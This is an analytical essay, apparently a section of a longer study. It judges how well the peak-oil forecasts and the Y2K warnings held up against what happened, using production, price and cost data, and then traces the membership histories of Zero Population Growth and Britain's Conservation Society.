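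Campbell and Laherrère had good reasons to distrust the official figures. In the late 1980s, six members of OPEC raised their stated reserves by between 42% and 197% without any major discovery, at a time when larger reserves entitled a member to export more. Companies also kept raising their estimates for old fields, which made it look as if they were finding new oil. Campbell and Laherrère assigned each revision to the year the field was discovered. By that count, discovery had peaked in the early 1960s, and in the 1990s the industry was finding about seven billion barrels a year while pumping more than three times as much. They estimated that 800 billion barrels had already been pumped and about 1,000 billion remained.

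They argued that an error of a few hundred billion barrels would not shift the date of the peak much. One of the most optimistic estimates of the time put the remaining oil at about 2,000 billion barrels, and its author still expected a peak in 2020. A delay of ten or fifteen years may matter little to a government that needs decades to replace its vehicles and power stations, but it matters a great deal to someone who changes jobs because they expect the peak by 2010.

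Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, gave more exact dates, but they held up less well. *The Many Wrong Predictions of Ken Deffeyes* (2006), a post on the hostile blog Peak Oil Debunked, quotes him as 99% confident that 2004 would be the top of the smoothed production curve. He then chose Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005, as the peak. In *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (2006), he moved it to 16 December 2005 and declared that his career as a prophet was over and he was now a historian. He also wrote there that "by 2025, we're going to be back in the Stone Age", a remark he later backed away from.

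Deffeyes's remark took the forecast well beyond geology. Campbell and Laherrère had written that, with enough preparation, the transition "need not be traumatic". Campbell was gloomier that year in The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Oil May Soon Run Low*, where he called the implications staggering because billions of people depended on farm machinery for their food. The peakists' argument for collapse relied on several steps beyond the geology.

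1. After the peak, production falls year after year.
2. Demand keeps rising, because growing economies need more fuel.
3. The price therefore climbs steeply and stays high.
4. Substitutes cannot arrive in time, since almost all transport and much of farming run on oil.
5. Recession turns into shortages, and in the end industrial society breaks down.

The fourth step had respectable support. In 2005 Robert Hirsch and two colleagues reported to the US Department of Energy that a crash programme would have to start about twenty years before the peak to avoid a serious fuel shortage. The last step had much less support, yet Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, who surveyed the peakists, found that it was central to their beliefs. Frank Kaminski's 2017 review of Schneider-Mayerson's book *Peak Oil* quotes their shared conviction that scarcity would bring "the imminent collapse of industrial society".

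### What happened to output and prices

The world figures below include all liquid fuels, such as crude, liquids from natural gas, and biofuels. Prices are yearly averages for Brent, the main international benchmark, and are not adjusted for inflation. The figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The 2025 figures are the agencies' numbers as reported in The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026) and Rigzone's *EIA Pushes 2026 USA Oil Output Forecast Closer to 14MM Bpd* (2026) and *EIA Raises USA Oil Production Forecast for 2026, 2027* (2026).

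| Year | World supply (million barrels a day) | US crude (million barrels a day) | Brent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 75 | 6.3 | $13 |
| 2005 | about 85 | 5.2 | $55 |
| 2008 | about 86 | 5.0 | $97 |
| 2012 | about 91 | 6.5 | $112 |
| 2016 | about 97 | 8.8 | $44 |
| 2019 | about 100 | 12.3 | $64 |
| 2025 | about 106 | 13.6 | $69 |

From 2005 to 2008 the peakists seemed right. Oil supply hardly grew, and the price rose to about $145 a barrel in July 2008. The economist James Hamilton has argued that the shock helped push the United States into recession.

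High prices then made it worth drilling shale that companies had long known about and mostly left alone. Shale holds oil in pores too small and poorly connected for it to flow to an ordinary well. Companies drill down to the shale layer, then sideways along it for a mile or more, and pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and prop the cracks open. US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and was about 40% above it in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, Brent was cheaper in 2025 than in 2005. On 20 April 2020, when the pandemic had reduced driving and storage tanks were filling up, some American sellers paid buyers to take oil away.

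Output did fall sharply in 2026, because fighting in Iran, which began on 28 February, disrupted exports from the Gulf. The IEA estimates that world output from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, a drop of between 7% and 8% (Trend, *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027*, 2026). The benchmark price for North Sea crude reached $136 in early October and had fallen to about $93 by mid-November, as Gulf exports recovered. The IEA expects supply to reach a record of about 108 million barrels a day in 2027.

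The war partly tests the argument for collapse, though it does not support the geological forecast. With r at 5%, ten years after the peak, production on Hubbert's curve is only 6% below its maximum. The world lost more than that within months, and the result was expensive diesel and lower demand, not a return to the Stone Age. The test is incomplete because everyone expected the oil to come back and countries could draw on their stocks in the meantime, which they could not do for twenty years.

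### Conventional crude

The record for conventional crude fits Campbell and Laherrère's forecast much better. They had given 2010 as the latest date for the start of the decline. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* for 2018 reported that conventional output had peaked in 2008 at 69.5 million barrels a day and had since fallen by about 2.5 million. That fall of about 4% is close to what their method implies, though it looks too gentle for a predicted crisis. With r at 5%, the curve drops by only about 5% in the first nine years.

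Conventional output depends on more than geology, since OPEC members hold back oil to support the price and cheaper shale drew investment away from conventional fields. A peak in one category of oil also matters less if another category can fill the gap. Campbell and Laherrère had considered this, but thought the industry would struggle to find the time and money to expand unconventional production quickly enough. A caption in their article also forecast that conventional and unconventional output combined would begin a lasting decline within ten years, which did not happen.

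### The Simmons–Tierney bet

Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker for the energy industry, argued in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005) that Saudi Arabia's largest oil fields were close to decline. That August he bet $5,000 against John Tierney, a *New York Times* columnist and an admirer of Julian Simon. Simmons would win if oil averaged at least $200 a barrel in 2010, measured in 2005 dollars. Oil cost about $65 a barrel when they made the bet. Simon's widow, Rita, put up part of Tierney's stake.

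For three years Simmons looked shrewd, and then the oil price crashed along with the world economy. Tierney reported in December 2010 that the average for the year was just under $80, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost.

This bet was a better test than the one between Simon and Ehrlich, because the peakists' case depended on the price of oil. But $200 was an extreme threshold. Even the highest price of the 2026 war was only about $80 in 2005 dollars. Simmons would have lost at $150 too, although oil at $71 was still nearly five times as expensive as in 1998, after inflation. If the peakist view gave him an even chance of winning and the ordinary view gave him one chance in twenty, his loss should have left an undecided observer favouring the ordinary view by about two to one. Much of the geology remained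 an open question at those odds, but Simmons's confidence was not justified.

### Greer's diagnosis

The clearest account of the error comes from a member of the movement, John Michael Greer, who had blogged about peak oil since 2006. *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Greer, 2016) argued that peakists had combined sound facts about geology with the unexamined assumption that geology, not economics, would determine how fast people extracted the remaining oil. They therefore expected the price to climb quickly as production declined. Optimists thought the price rise would force governments to act, and pessimists thought it was already too late.

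In Greer's account, geology sets only an upper limit on production, and prices determine how far below that limit it stays. When the price spikes, consumers buy less and producers rush into tar sands and shale, which brings the price down. Cheap oil then encourages people to use more and drives high-cost producers out of business, so the price recovers. Prices therefore swing up and down instead of making one climb that nobody could ignore. He places the second spike in 2014 and 2015, which is slightly late, since prices stayed above $100 for most of 2011 to mid-2014 and then fell by more than half. The cycle he describes is still visible in the price record.

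The same point applies to the equation, because K, the total amount of oil that people will ever extract, depends on what they will pay. American companies could count oil as proved reserves only if they could recover it profitably at current prices. Hubbert listed 300 to 500 billion barrels in the tar sands of Alberta but left them out of his total for crude. When the price rises far enough, such oil is added to the total and the peak comes later, even without new discoveries.

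Campbell and Laherrère did consider prices. They noted that after oil became very expensive in the early 1980s, companies searched the whole world with new technology and found little. This was a fair argument about finding new fields of conventional oil, but it did not cover known oil that was too expensive to produce.

EIA forecasts from 2026 show the effect of price on expected oil output over a few months in which the geology did not change. In January, before the war, the EIA expected cheap oil to cut US output to 13.25 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Crude Oil Production Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026). In March it raised its price forecast and put 2027 output at 13.83 million, and by July it expected 14.03 million. Price was not the only reason for the change. Rigzone's *Higher Oil Prices Lead to More USA Production in EIA Forecast* (2026) mentions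 that the EIA had also adopted a new forecasting model in March and was expecting more pipelines in Texas.

Greer has a stake in this account, because he had been warning the movement about economic factors since 2007. But he still expects a long industrial decline, so he had no motive to flatter the movement's critics.

### Is the peak only postponed?

Peakists could reply that shale delayed the peak but did not prevent it. A long-standing peakist made this case in *After the Peak*, an essay published in February 2015 by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Conventional production had begun to slip in 2005, slightly ahead of schedule. Laherrère had since allowed for unconventional oil and put the peak for all liquids at around 2015. The writer expected the US shale boom to go bust in about 2016 and thought that production would probably not start growing again even if prices recovered.

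US output did drop in 2016, by about 6%, then rose by about 40% in three years. World supply in 2025 was roughly 10% higher than in 2015. Peakists had corrected the total but not the reasoning, so their second predicted date was wrong for the same reason as the first.

The forecast of a peak in conventional crude was right to within a few years. The dated forecasts of a peak in all oil were wrong, as was the forecast of a collapse by 2025. Peakists can still call one claim postponed, that production will peak one day, but no economist ever needed to deny it. Nobody could plan a career around that claim, because it includes neither a date nor an estimate of how bad the peak will be.

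The warnings weren't the reason the crisis never came, either. The 2015 essay concedes that peakists spent most of their efforts struggling to be heard and had minimal effect on energy policy. Drillers turned to shale because the price of oil made it profitable. The alarm of the 1970s has a better claim to some of the credit, since it led the US government to fund early research on extracting gas from shale, but that was a generation before the peakists.

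Meanwhile energy analysts had begun to ask when oil demand would peak. In 2023 the IEA forecast that this would happen before 2030, as electric cars and greater efficiency reduced petrol use. It later became less sure. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Forecasts Global Oil Market Surplus Of Up To 4.09 million BPD* (2025) reports an IEA projection that consumption will grow by 13% by 2050 if governments add no new policies. In another scenario in the same outlook, demand levels off around 2030.

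Oil production would also rise and then fall if demand peaked, but the decline would come from people wanting less oil rather than from scarcity. Pennsylvania's anthracite production has closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve, as Deming points out, yet plenty of the coal is still in the ground because customers switched to other fuels. If the same happens to oil, its price will tend to fall as production declines, and the chain of consequences the peakists predicted will not start. For the climate activists among them, cheap and plentiful oil is also a worse danger than scarcity.

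So when the peak comes, the price will be the best guide to its cause. Years of falling output at high prices, with companies drilling hard, would suggest scarcity, while falling output at low prices would suggest weak demand. Ron Patterson, another peakist quoted in the 2015 essay, had already given up this test, because he thought people would probably remember the peak as a time of glut. He may be right, since a record year of production is likely to be a year of plenty. But someone who counts both a glut and a shortage as signs of the peak has no observation left that could change their mind.

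## Y2K: a disaster averted or a danger overstated

By the first week of January 2000, it was clear that computers had come through the change of century with only minor trouble. People have argued ever since about whether repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Successful prevention can make a real danger look exaggerated (the prevention paradox), but Y2K is easier to judge than most cases because some countries, firms and schools did far less repair work than others.

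Forecasts of the damage varied. In 1998 the OECD warned that significant economic harm was likely in the short term. The US government expected no national breakdown as long as the repairs went ahead. A minority claimed, as Ehrlich had about famine, that it was too late to prevent society from collapsing, and events refuted them within a day. The remaining question is whether the warnings about what would have happened if nobody had acted were right.

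### The date fault and its repair

Early computers inherited their record formats from punch cards. The most common card had 80 columns, each holding about one character, so people left the century out of dates to save space, and programmers kept doing so. A program that calculates ages from two-digit years gives the right answer throughout the twentieth century. For a customer born in 1940, it calculates 99 − 40 = 59 in 1999, but 00 − 40 = −40 in 2000. Depending on how it handles negative ages, the program might then stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat a 60-year-old as 40.

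Some of these errors appeared long before 2000, because software also handles future dates. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, gave an example in a Columbia Engineering oral history. In the late 1980s a British grocer, which he thought was Marks & Spencer, received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00. The stock software read this as January 1900 and rejected the meat as more than 80 years old. The grocer reordered, and the software rejected the replacement too.

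Programmers could deal with the fault in several ways.

- Date expansion meant rewriting the program and its files to use four-digit years. It was the most thorough repair, but it also changed the data that the program exchanged with others, so those needed rewriting too. A bank could easily have 50,000 programs, and some firms had lost the original code.
- Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them. In the version that The Conversation describes, 00 to 50 meant 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 meant 1951 to 1999. This was quicker, but it could go wrong if two linked systems put the dividing line in different places. If one divided at 50 and the other at 30, the year 40 meant 2040 in the first and 1940 in the second.
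- Replacement meant buying a new system, or a new circuit board if the fault was in the hardware.
- Turning the clock back bought time. A machine set to 1972 would even show the right weekdays, since 1972 and 2000 have the same calendar.

Testing was often a bigger job than finding and changing the code. Young (2000), a project manager who spent most of three years on Y2K, reported in *Reflection on Y2K* that testing took between 50% and 80% of the effort, because his colleagues retested almost everything in case they had missed something. Testers couldn't safely set a working computer's clock forward to see what happened. According to Archives of IT, licensed software might treat its licence as expired and delete itself, and databases might erase records that were still current.

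### Embedded chips

The people who feared a general collapse worried most about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and power-station controls. John Koskinen chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American preparations. In the US Department of State interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he put the number of chips at 30 to 50 billion and recalled that no manufacturer or power company could tell him how many were at risk. Owners could not fix most of them with new software, so they would have to find and replace each faulty one.

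The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that in late 1998 and early 1999 analysts had projected a chip failure rate of 2–3%. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. With 40 billion chips, a 2% rate would mean 800 million failures and a 0.001% rate 400,000.

The rate was so low because most chips do not use the date. Airport runway lights, for example, contained chips that did not use it, but they sent information to control software that did. Engineers could find and update that software far more easily than billions of chips. Thomas (2017) gave much higher figures in a lecture, saying that about 5% of embedded systems failed tests, as did 50–80% of the most sophisticated ones. The figures probably differ because one system may contain many chips as well as the software that runs them.

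### What it cost

Only the American federal government kept a reasonably good count of its own spending, about $8.5 billion. The larger totals are estimates.

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| A *Newsweek* journalist | no figure | $500 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner Group, a technology consultancy | $150–225 billion | $300 billion |
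| US Commerce Department, with Koskinen's extension to the world | about $100 billion | about $200 billion |

Koskinen estimated the world's spending at $200 billion by assuming that the United States accounted for about half of it. He regarded the early forecasts of $300–600 billion as guesses. Peter de Jager, the Canadian programmer whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" made the problem widely known, puts the total at $300–400 billion.

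All these figures include money that organisations would have spent anyway. Koskinen said many companies scrapped old systems they had intended to replace within two or three years. If a company buys a $100 million system two years early and could otherwise have earned 7% a year on the money, the true cost of buying early is about $13 million. Nobody can say how much Y2K really cost without knowing how much of the spending was brought forward.

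### Evidence that the repairs worked

Koskinen, who ran the American effort, believed that if everyone had stopped work on the problem in early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000, and banks could not have calculated what they owed. He was not a neutral judge, and the faults people found before 2000 are better evidence. Los Angeles County went through thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay staff or benefits. According to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, an American missile warning system malfunctioned when testers set its clocks forward to 1 January 2000.

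Some faults also got through. The Senate committee listed hundreds, of which these are typical.

- A bank's date error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.
- About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900.
- The ground station of an American military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- Hospitals in Sweden and Egypt reported trouble with kidney dialysis machines.

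The list is only a rough guide, because the committee could not verify each incident or be sure that the date had caused it. Repairs caused some of the incidents, such as the wrong utility bills sent to 20,000 customers in Manatee County, Florida. Others were later exaggerated. Koskinen recalled in American RadioWorks' *Separating Hype from Reality* that wind-shear detectors went out at every major airport, but the committee counted eight sites. The list may also leave out failures, since firms and governments had no reason to publicise those they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found some there.

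In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2001), a management scholar at George Washington University, described a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000. The managers estimated that 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% significantly interrupted one. The people who had done the work were as surprised as anyone by how smoothly the change went. An electricity researcher told an annoyed member of the audience that his colleagues had thought the grid would work but had not been sure. So these managers, at least, had not knowingly overstated the danger.

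The President's Council defended the effort in its final report of March 2000. It cited surveys from before the date change in which more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. The Council concluded that most Y2K problems "could be fixed without people being inconvenienced". The figure shows that the fault was common, but it also suggests that many organisations could have waited for it to appear before fixing it.

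### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had doubted the alarm in the Australian press since 1998, so his criticism did not rest on hindsight. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, accepted that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argued that most of the money was wasted. He thought most organisations should have chosen fix on failure, which means repairing a system only after it breaks.

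The choice can be put as a rule. Let C be the cost of repairing a system in advance, p the chance that it fails if left alone, F the cost of fixing it after it fails, and L the damage it does in the meantime. Repairing in advance is worthwhile when

C < p(F + L)

Suppose a county can repair its payroll system for $2 million. Without the repair, the system has a 60% chance of failing, which would cost $3 million in emergency repairs and $10 million in disruption. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × $13 million, or $7.8 million, so the county should make the repair. A shop that would have to pay a consultant $5,000 to avoid a 20% chance of a $1,500 loss should wait, because its expected loss is only $300. These figures are invented, but they show how two people could honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same bug.

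Quiggin also thought the general alarm ignored how people live with computers. Software always has bugs, so organisations keep manual procedures and safety mechanisms, such as railway barriers that drop shut when the power fails. He reasoned that programmers careless enough to store two-digit years would also have mishandled leap years, yet no leap year had produced a crisis. The leap-year comparison is weak, since an error of one day does much less damage than an error of a hundred years. His point about ordinary bugs is better, but ordinary bugs usually strike different organisations at different times. The date fault threatened to strike many at once, when they would all need the same programmers, which raises both F and L.

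### Italy, Eastern Europe, schools and small firms

Quiggin's best evidence came from places that had done little to prepare. Italy did not appoint a coordinator until late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Much of Eastern Europe had more urgent problems. In the United States, the Senate committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reported in February 1999 that over 90% of doctors' offices and half of small and medium-sized businesses had yet to address it. That October, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen*, the government said that more than a third of public school districts were not ready. None of these places or groups had a wave of serious failures.

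The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored to help countries prepare, compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems each had. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but no significant difference in outcomes was yet apparent. The centre attributed the spending gap partly to countries that depended more on computers spending proportionately more. Because the index already adjusted for the number of systems, this explanation works only if Swedish systems were also much harder to repair than Bulgarian ones. They may have been, since a mainframe full of old custom programs takes far more work to repair than a desktop computer.

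The first of the two usual replies that Quiggin answered is that less advanced countries depended less on computers. He found this plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that less advanced users should have suffered more, since they relied more on old code. That argument works only among countries that had computerised similar parts of their economies, because a power station with dials and hand-operated valves is less advanced but has no date fault.

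The second reply is that late starters benefited from other people's work. Quiggin objected that this does not fit the claim that everyone had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and asked why Australia had not also waited and copied. The centre's account of the late starters answers the first objection. Early investigators had to check everything because nobody knew where the faults were. They found that elevators, for instance, were fine and that chemical plants had only a few critical systems at risk, and they published the results. Owners who started in 1999 could go straight to the equipment that mattered.

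Software repair became cheaper too. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 a line, and automated tools later cut that to a few pennies. On those figures, a firm with ten million lines would have paid $10–20 million in 1996 and a few hundred thousand dollars if it had waited. The real saving was smaller. Young found that the tools did less than promised, and the testing still had to be done. Large organisations could not wait. American federal agencies started a coordinated effort in 1995 and were still working on it in 1999. But Quiggin's question still applies to the many Australian organisations that had simple systems and could have waited a year.

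The strongest reply on Italy is that essential services there did get repairs. When the Italian coordinator began to check with key utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby attributes this to multinational companies, which had been working with their local suppliers without telling the government. The press report *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* mentions that Motorola paid for overtime support for Italian paging and radio networks. Power stations in Russia and Ukraine had faults in their automatic controls, and operators ran the plants by hand. American and European engineers had also helped both countries with essential repairs.

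The example of Italy and Russia suggests that a country could get by without a large government campaign, but it is poor evidence that power companies could have done without repairs. Italy also had more trouble than people remember, though not enough to stop the country. The Senate committee listed failures in court systems in Naples and Venice, a court system in Bari that erased its 1999 data, and billing errors at Telecom Italia.

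Schools and small firms are a better test, because fewer outsiders were helping them. They received corrected versions of packaged software, as The Conversation points out, but many had made no organised effort to find faults. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success* (2000), Koskinen told reporters on 2 January 2000 that most of the businesses still at risk had five or fewer employees. The President's Council later admitted that it had no good way of knowing how many of the country's 23 million small businesses had problems. Even so, widespread closures would have been hard to miss. For these users, Quiggin's conclusion is very probably right.

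### The inference from 1999

Quiggin also argued that people could have known this in advance. Many systems had to handle dates in 2000 during 1999, because they made forecasts or because an organisation's financial year 2000 had begun. Gartner estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% over the rest of the year. There should therefore be about 1.9 failures in 2000 for each one in 1999 (65 ÷ 35). Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even if all repairs stopped.

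Zero is the best single guess, but it is uncertain. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, and the failures had been independent, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. An expected number above about three is therefore unlikely for 1999, which makes one above five or six unlikely for 2000. Even five or six would be very few for a worldwide emergency.

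The inference depends on 1999 being a fair sample, and there are two reasons to doubt it. The first is that programmers were repairing systems throughout the period, and sensible managers started with those that would fail soonest. For example, 1,000 critical systems might have serious faults, with 350 due to fail in 1999 and 650 in 2000. If managers repaired the 350 in time, nothing would fail in 1999, just as if there had been no serious faults. If they then stopped, 650 systems would fail the next year. By late 1999, according to the White House's *11th Quarterly Report*, federal agencies had finished work on 6,167 of their 6,175 most critical systems. A quiet autumn in those agencies is almost no evidence of what unrepaired versions would have done.

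Quiggin could reply that some organisations whose financial year began in 1999 were poorly prepared and still had no disasters. This is a good answer for organisations like them, but large banks and government departments were among the best prepared, so it does not show what would have happened to the biggest systems without that preparation.

The second reason is that 1999 did not test every kind of system. A budgeting program has to handle dates in 2000 well in advance, but a controller that uses only today's date doesn't have to until midnight on 31 December. Gartner's own chart showed a spike in embedded-system failures at that moment, and its figure of 10% for a single day is about a hundred times the average daily rate for 1999. Staff who could fix each failure as it came in 1999 might not have coped with so many at once.

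Some insiders still drew a conclusion close to Quiggin's. Thomas told Columbia Engineering that he was fairly confident by late 1999 because there had been no growing flood of failures, but he still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water. Even if the inference had been perfect, organisations could have saved only the money they had not yet spent, and those that started preparing in 1995 or 1996 had probably spent most of theirs.

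### Who would take the blame

Quiggin thought consultants took advantage of the scare but did not invent it. He argued that each manager had good personal reasons to overspend. Suppose repairing a system costs $1 million, and leaving it alone carries a 2% chance of a $20 million failure. The average loss from waiting is $400,000, so the organisation should wait. But a manager who waits gets little credit if all goes well, and is blamed for ignoring a famous warning if the system fails. A manager who repairs the system is safe, because people can always credit the repair if nothing goes wrong.

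The threat of lawsuits made the imbalance worse, especially in the United States. Jurors could easily understand a two-digit date, and Quiggin expected them to punish any firm that had knowingly left the fault in place. He thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, did the most to fix the fault. Young reported that some companies began serious work only when directors learned they could be personally liable.

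People on the other side of the argument described the same pressures. Koskinen remarked that nobody could acceptably say "Look how much money I saved" after a major failure. In another account by Umpleby, the manager of a large British project kept quiet about his view that the effects would be small, because he needed top managers to stay worried enough to support him. Voicing his doubts would have helped everyone else but hurt him. Quiggin suggested that governments should appoint someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when considering a new saint.

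These incentives would have encouraged spending whether or not the danger was real, so they don't prove that the spending was excessive. Earlier, incentives had discouraged spending. When de Jager warned his boss at IBM about the problem in 1978, the boss told him to relax because somebody would fix it by 2000. Young met companies that put off the work because it brought in no revenue. Managers who acted early paid for a benefit that their successors would receive. Spending became the safe choice only when the date was close and the problem was widely known, and the late start probably made the repairs more expensive.

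### Verdicts by type of system

| Systems | Likely result without repair | Verdict on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Large, linked systems that calculate with dates, such as bank accounts, payrolls and benefits | Many would have stopped or produced wrong results | Averted |
| Control software in power, telephone and transport networks | Some faults, which staff could often work around by hand | Partly averted, though a lasting national breakdown was never likely |
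| Chips in lifts, ovens and most other equipment | Almost no effect | Refuted |
| Ordinary computers in schools and small firms | Minor faults that owners could fix as they appeared | Refuted as a serious danger |

The verdict that Y2K was a disaster averted depends heavily on people who worked on the repairs, but their evidence includes particular faults in particular systems, and the arithmetic behind those faults is beyond dispute. Even Quiggin has always made an exception for critical systems. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, he agreed that the effort was a success from the viewpoint of programmers in large organisations. He also wrote that the President's Council had endorsed "fix on failure" for small businesses, but this was his inference, as the Council said only that small firms could usually fix problems quickly.

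The remaining dispute is about systems that mattered to large organisations without being critical. In the comments below Quiggin's essay, a programmer raised the cost of correcting miscalculated capital gains taxes. Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly fix them afterwards. Federal agencies had also repaired over 97% of their non-critical systems, and Young's colleagues tested almost everything they had. Much of the waste was probably in this non-critical work, but supporting Quiggin's claim that most of the money was wasted would require a breakdown of spending between critical and other systems, and nobody compiled one.

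### The evaluation that nobody carried out

Organisations could have gathered most of the missing evidence as they worked. Before repairing a system, they could have copied the old version to an isolated machine, set its clock to 2000, and recorded whether it failed, what the failure would have disrupted and how long the repair took. These are p, L and F in the rule above. Many testers must have seen such failures, but no government collected their results in a common form.

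Governments could have run an experiment on systems whose failure would harm nobody. An education department with 1,000 unprepared schools could have picked 300 at random, told them to fix their office computers only if the computers broke, and helped the other schools prepare. If none of the 300 had a serious failure, the department could have been about 95% confident that the true rate of such failures was below 1%. It would also have had to require every school to report its problems, since people tend not to mention faults they have already fixed.

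The Australian government published a 17-page report on the country's Y2K effort, which had cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the report did not attempt to compare costs and benefits. The US Senate committee on Y2K judged the spending necessary, relying on testimony and research it had seen in 1998 and early 1999. It published that judgement on 29 February 2000 and disbanded the same day, before most of the failures Gartner had forecast were due.

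## What became of the members and their organisations

The people who joined these movements risked very different amounts. Some only believed the forecast, and risked the price of a subscription and perhaps some teasing. Others prepared for the disaster by storing food, buying land or having fewer children. A smaller number changed their work because of it. These commitments differ mainly in how much a person can recover afterwards. People can eat stored food and sell land, but they can't get back ten years of a career, and at 60 it is usually too late to have another child.

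Organisations count subscriptions, but hardly anyone keeps track of people after they stop subscribing. So there is much better evidence about how many people believed each forecast than about what happened to those who built their lives around it.

### Zero Population Growth

Ehrlich founded ZPG with Richard Bowers, a Connecticut lawyer, and Charles Remington, a Yale entomologist. Snell's *Zero Population Growth* (2003), a student history that draws on the organisation's own magazine, reports that membership soon rose from a few hundred to more than 30,000. Tillock's 1976 sociology dissertation, *Group Size and Contributions to Collective Action*, reports that membership peaked at 37,000 in 1971 and was about 12,000 when she wrote. The table compares these figures with those of the Conservation Society, a British group that grew out of the same fear.

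| Year | ZPG | Conservation Society |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | a few hundred | – |
| 1970 | – | 2,800 |
| 1971 | 37,000 (peak of the first wave) | 5,700 |
| 1972 | – | 8,320 |
| 1973 | – | 8,700 (peak) |
| 1975–76 | about 12,000 | – |
| 1986 | – | 4,200 |
| 1998 | over 50,000 | closed in 1987 |

ZPG lost about two-thirds of its members in four or five years. They left too early for the failure of Ehrlich's forecast to be the reason, because it gave the famines until the end of the 1980s. Events even seemed to support him at the time, as wheat prices more than doubled between 1972 and 1974 and Bangladesh had a famine in 1974. Tillock links the decline to the wider environmental movement, which peaked in about 1970–71 and then faded from view. Members may also have thought ZPG had succeeded, since it had urged Americans to stop at two children, and from 1972 American women were having too few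 to replace the population in the long run.

Most members gave ZPG little more than a subscription. The biggest sacrifice anyone made was probably having a smaller family. NPG (2025), a group that campaigns for a smaller US population, addresses people who had two children or fewer because of ZPG and may now wonder whether it made any difference. ZPG also opened vasectomy clinics in the 1970s, and a vasectomy is hard to reverse. But family size was falling across the country, so many members probably had as many children as they would have had anyway, and only those who had wanted more gave up much.

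Nobody can say how many members of Zero Population Growth had the number of children they intended, or whether they were glad of it. For *Zero Population Growth, Inc*, Barnett surveyed members in September 1970 and again in April 1971, and asked how many children they intended to have. Learning how those plans turned out would have taken another survey twenty years later.

Even less is known about careers. ZPG consisted mostly of volunteers in self-governing local chapters and employed few people. Some early activists made population their life's work. William Ryerson, whom Snell interviewed, later founded the Population Media Center, which produces radio and television dramas that promote family planning. Judy Kunofsky, ZPG's president from 1977 to 1980, was still debating population in a Sierra Club forum in 1997. But people who stay in a field are easy to find, and these examples don't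 show what the 25,000 members who had left by 1975 went on to do.

In her dissertation, Tillock tested the economist Mancur Olson's theory that people contribute to large groups mainly for private benefits that only contributors receive, such as a magazine. She posted questionnaires to a random sample of members, and their answers supported Olson in fewer than half of her tests. Moral commitment to the goal seemed to matter more. So the third of the members who remained after the fashion had passed were probably those who cared most about population.

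They kept ZPG going until it grew again. In 1978 the Ehrlichs warned members that they were "in for a long battle", a remark that Population Connection (2025) still quotes with approval. ZPG had started training schoolteachers to teach about population in 1975, when membership was near its lowest, and Population Connection (2025) calls the programme the only one of its kind left in the United States. By 1998 ZPG had more members than at its 1971 peak, if the two counts are comparable.

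Population Connection's present size is less clear. It claims more than 40,000 members in its mission statement but mentions just over 30,000 donors in a fundraising appeal. By 2017, only four of its programme staff had joined before it changed its name in 2002 (Starkey, 2017, *Whatever Happened to "ZPG"?*). The organisation has lasted longer than both the forecast and the careers of most people who built it.

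### The Conservation Society

In March 1966 Douglas MacEwan, an agricultural scientist, wrote to two British newspapers proposing a society to fight the effects of population pressure, and about 400 people replied. Herring (2001), in *The Conservation Society*, traces what followed. Ehrlich agreed to be the society's president for 1972. When he spoke at Central Hall, Westminster, that January, 2,600 people filled the hall and several hundred more could not get in. Over 4,600 people joined in 1971–72, but half did not renew. Membership slowly shrank from late 1973, and the society closed in 1987.

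John Davoll, the society's director from 1971 until it closed, blamed outside events for its decline. The British birth rate had been falling since 1968, which undermined the society's warning that the country would have 74 million people by 2000 (it had about 59 million). Critics also found weaknesses in the popular "doomsday" reports, and after the oil shock of 1973 people worried more about inflation and recession.

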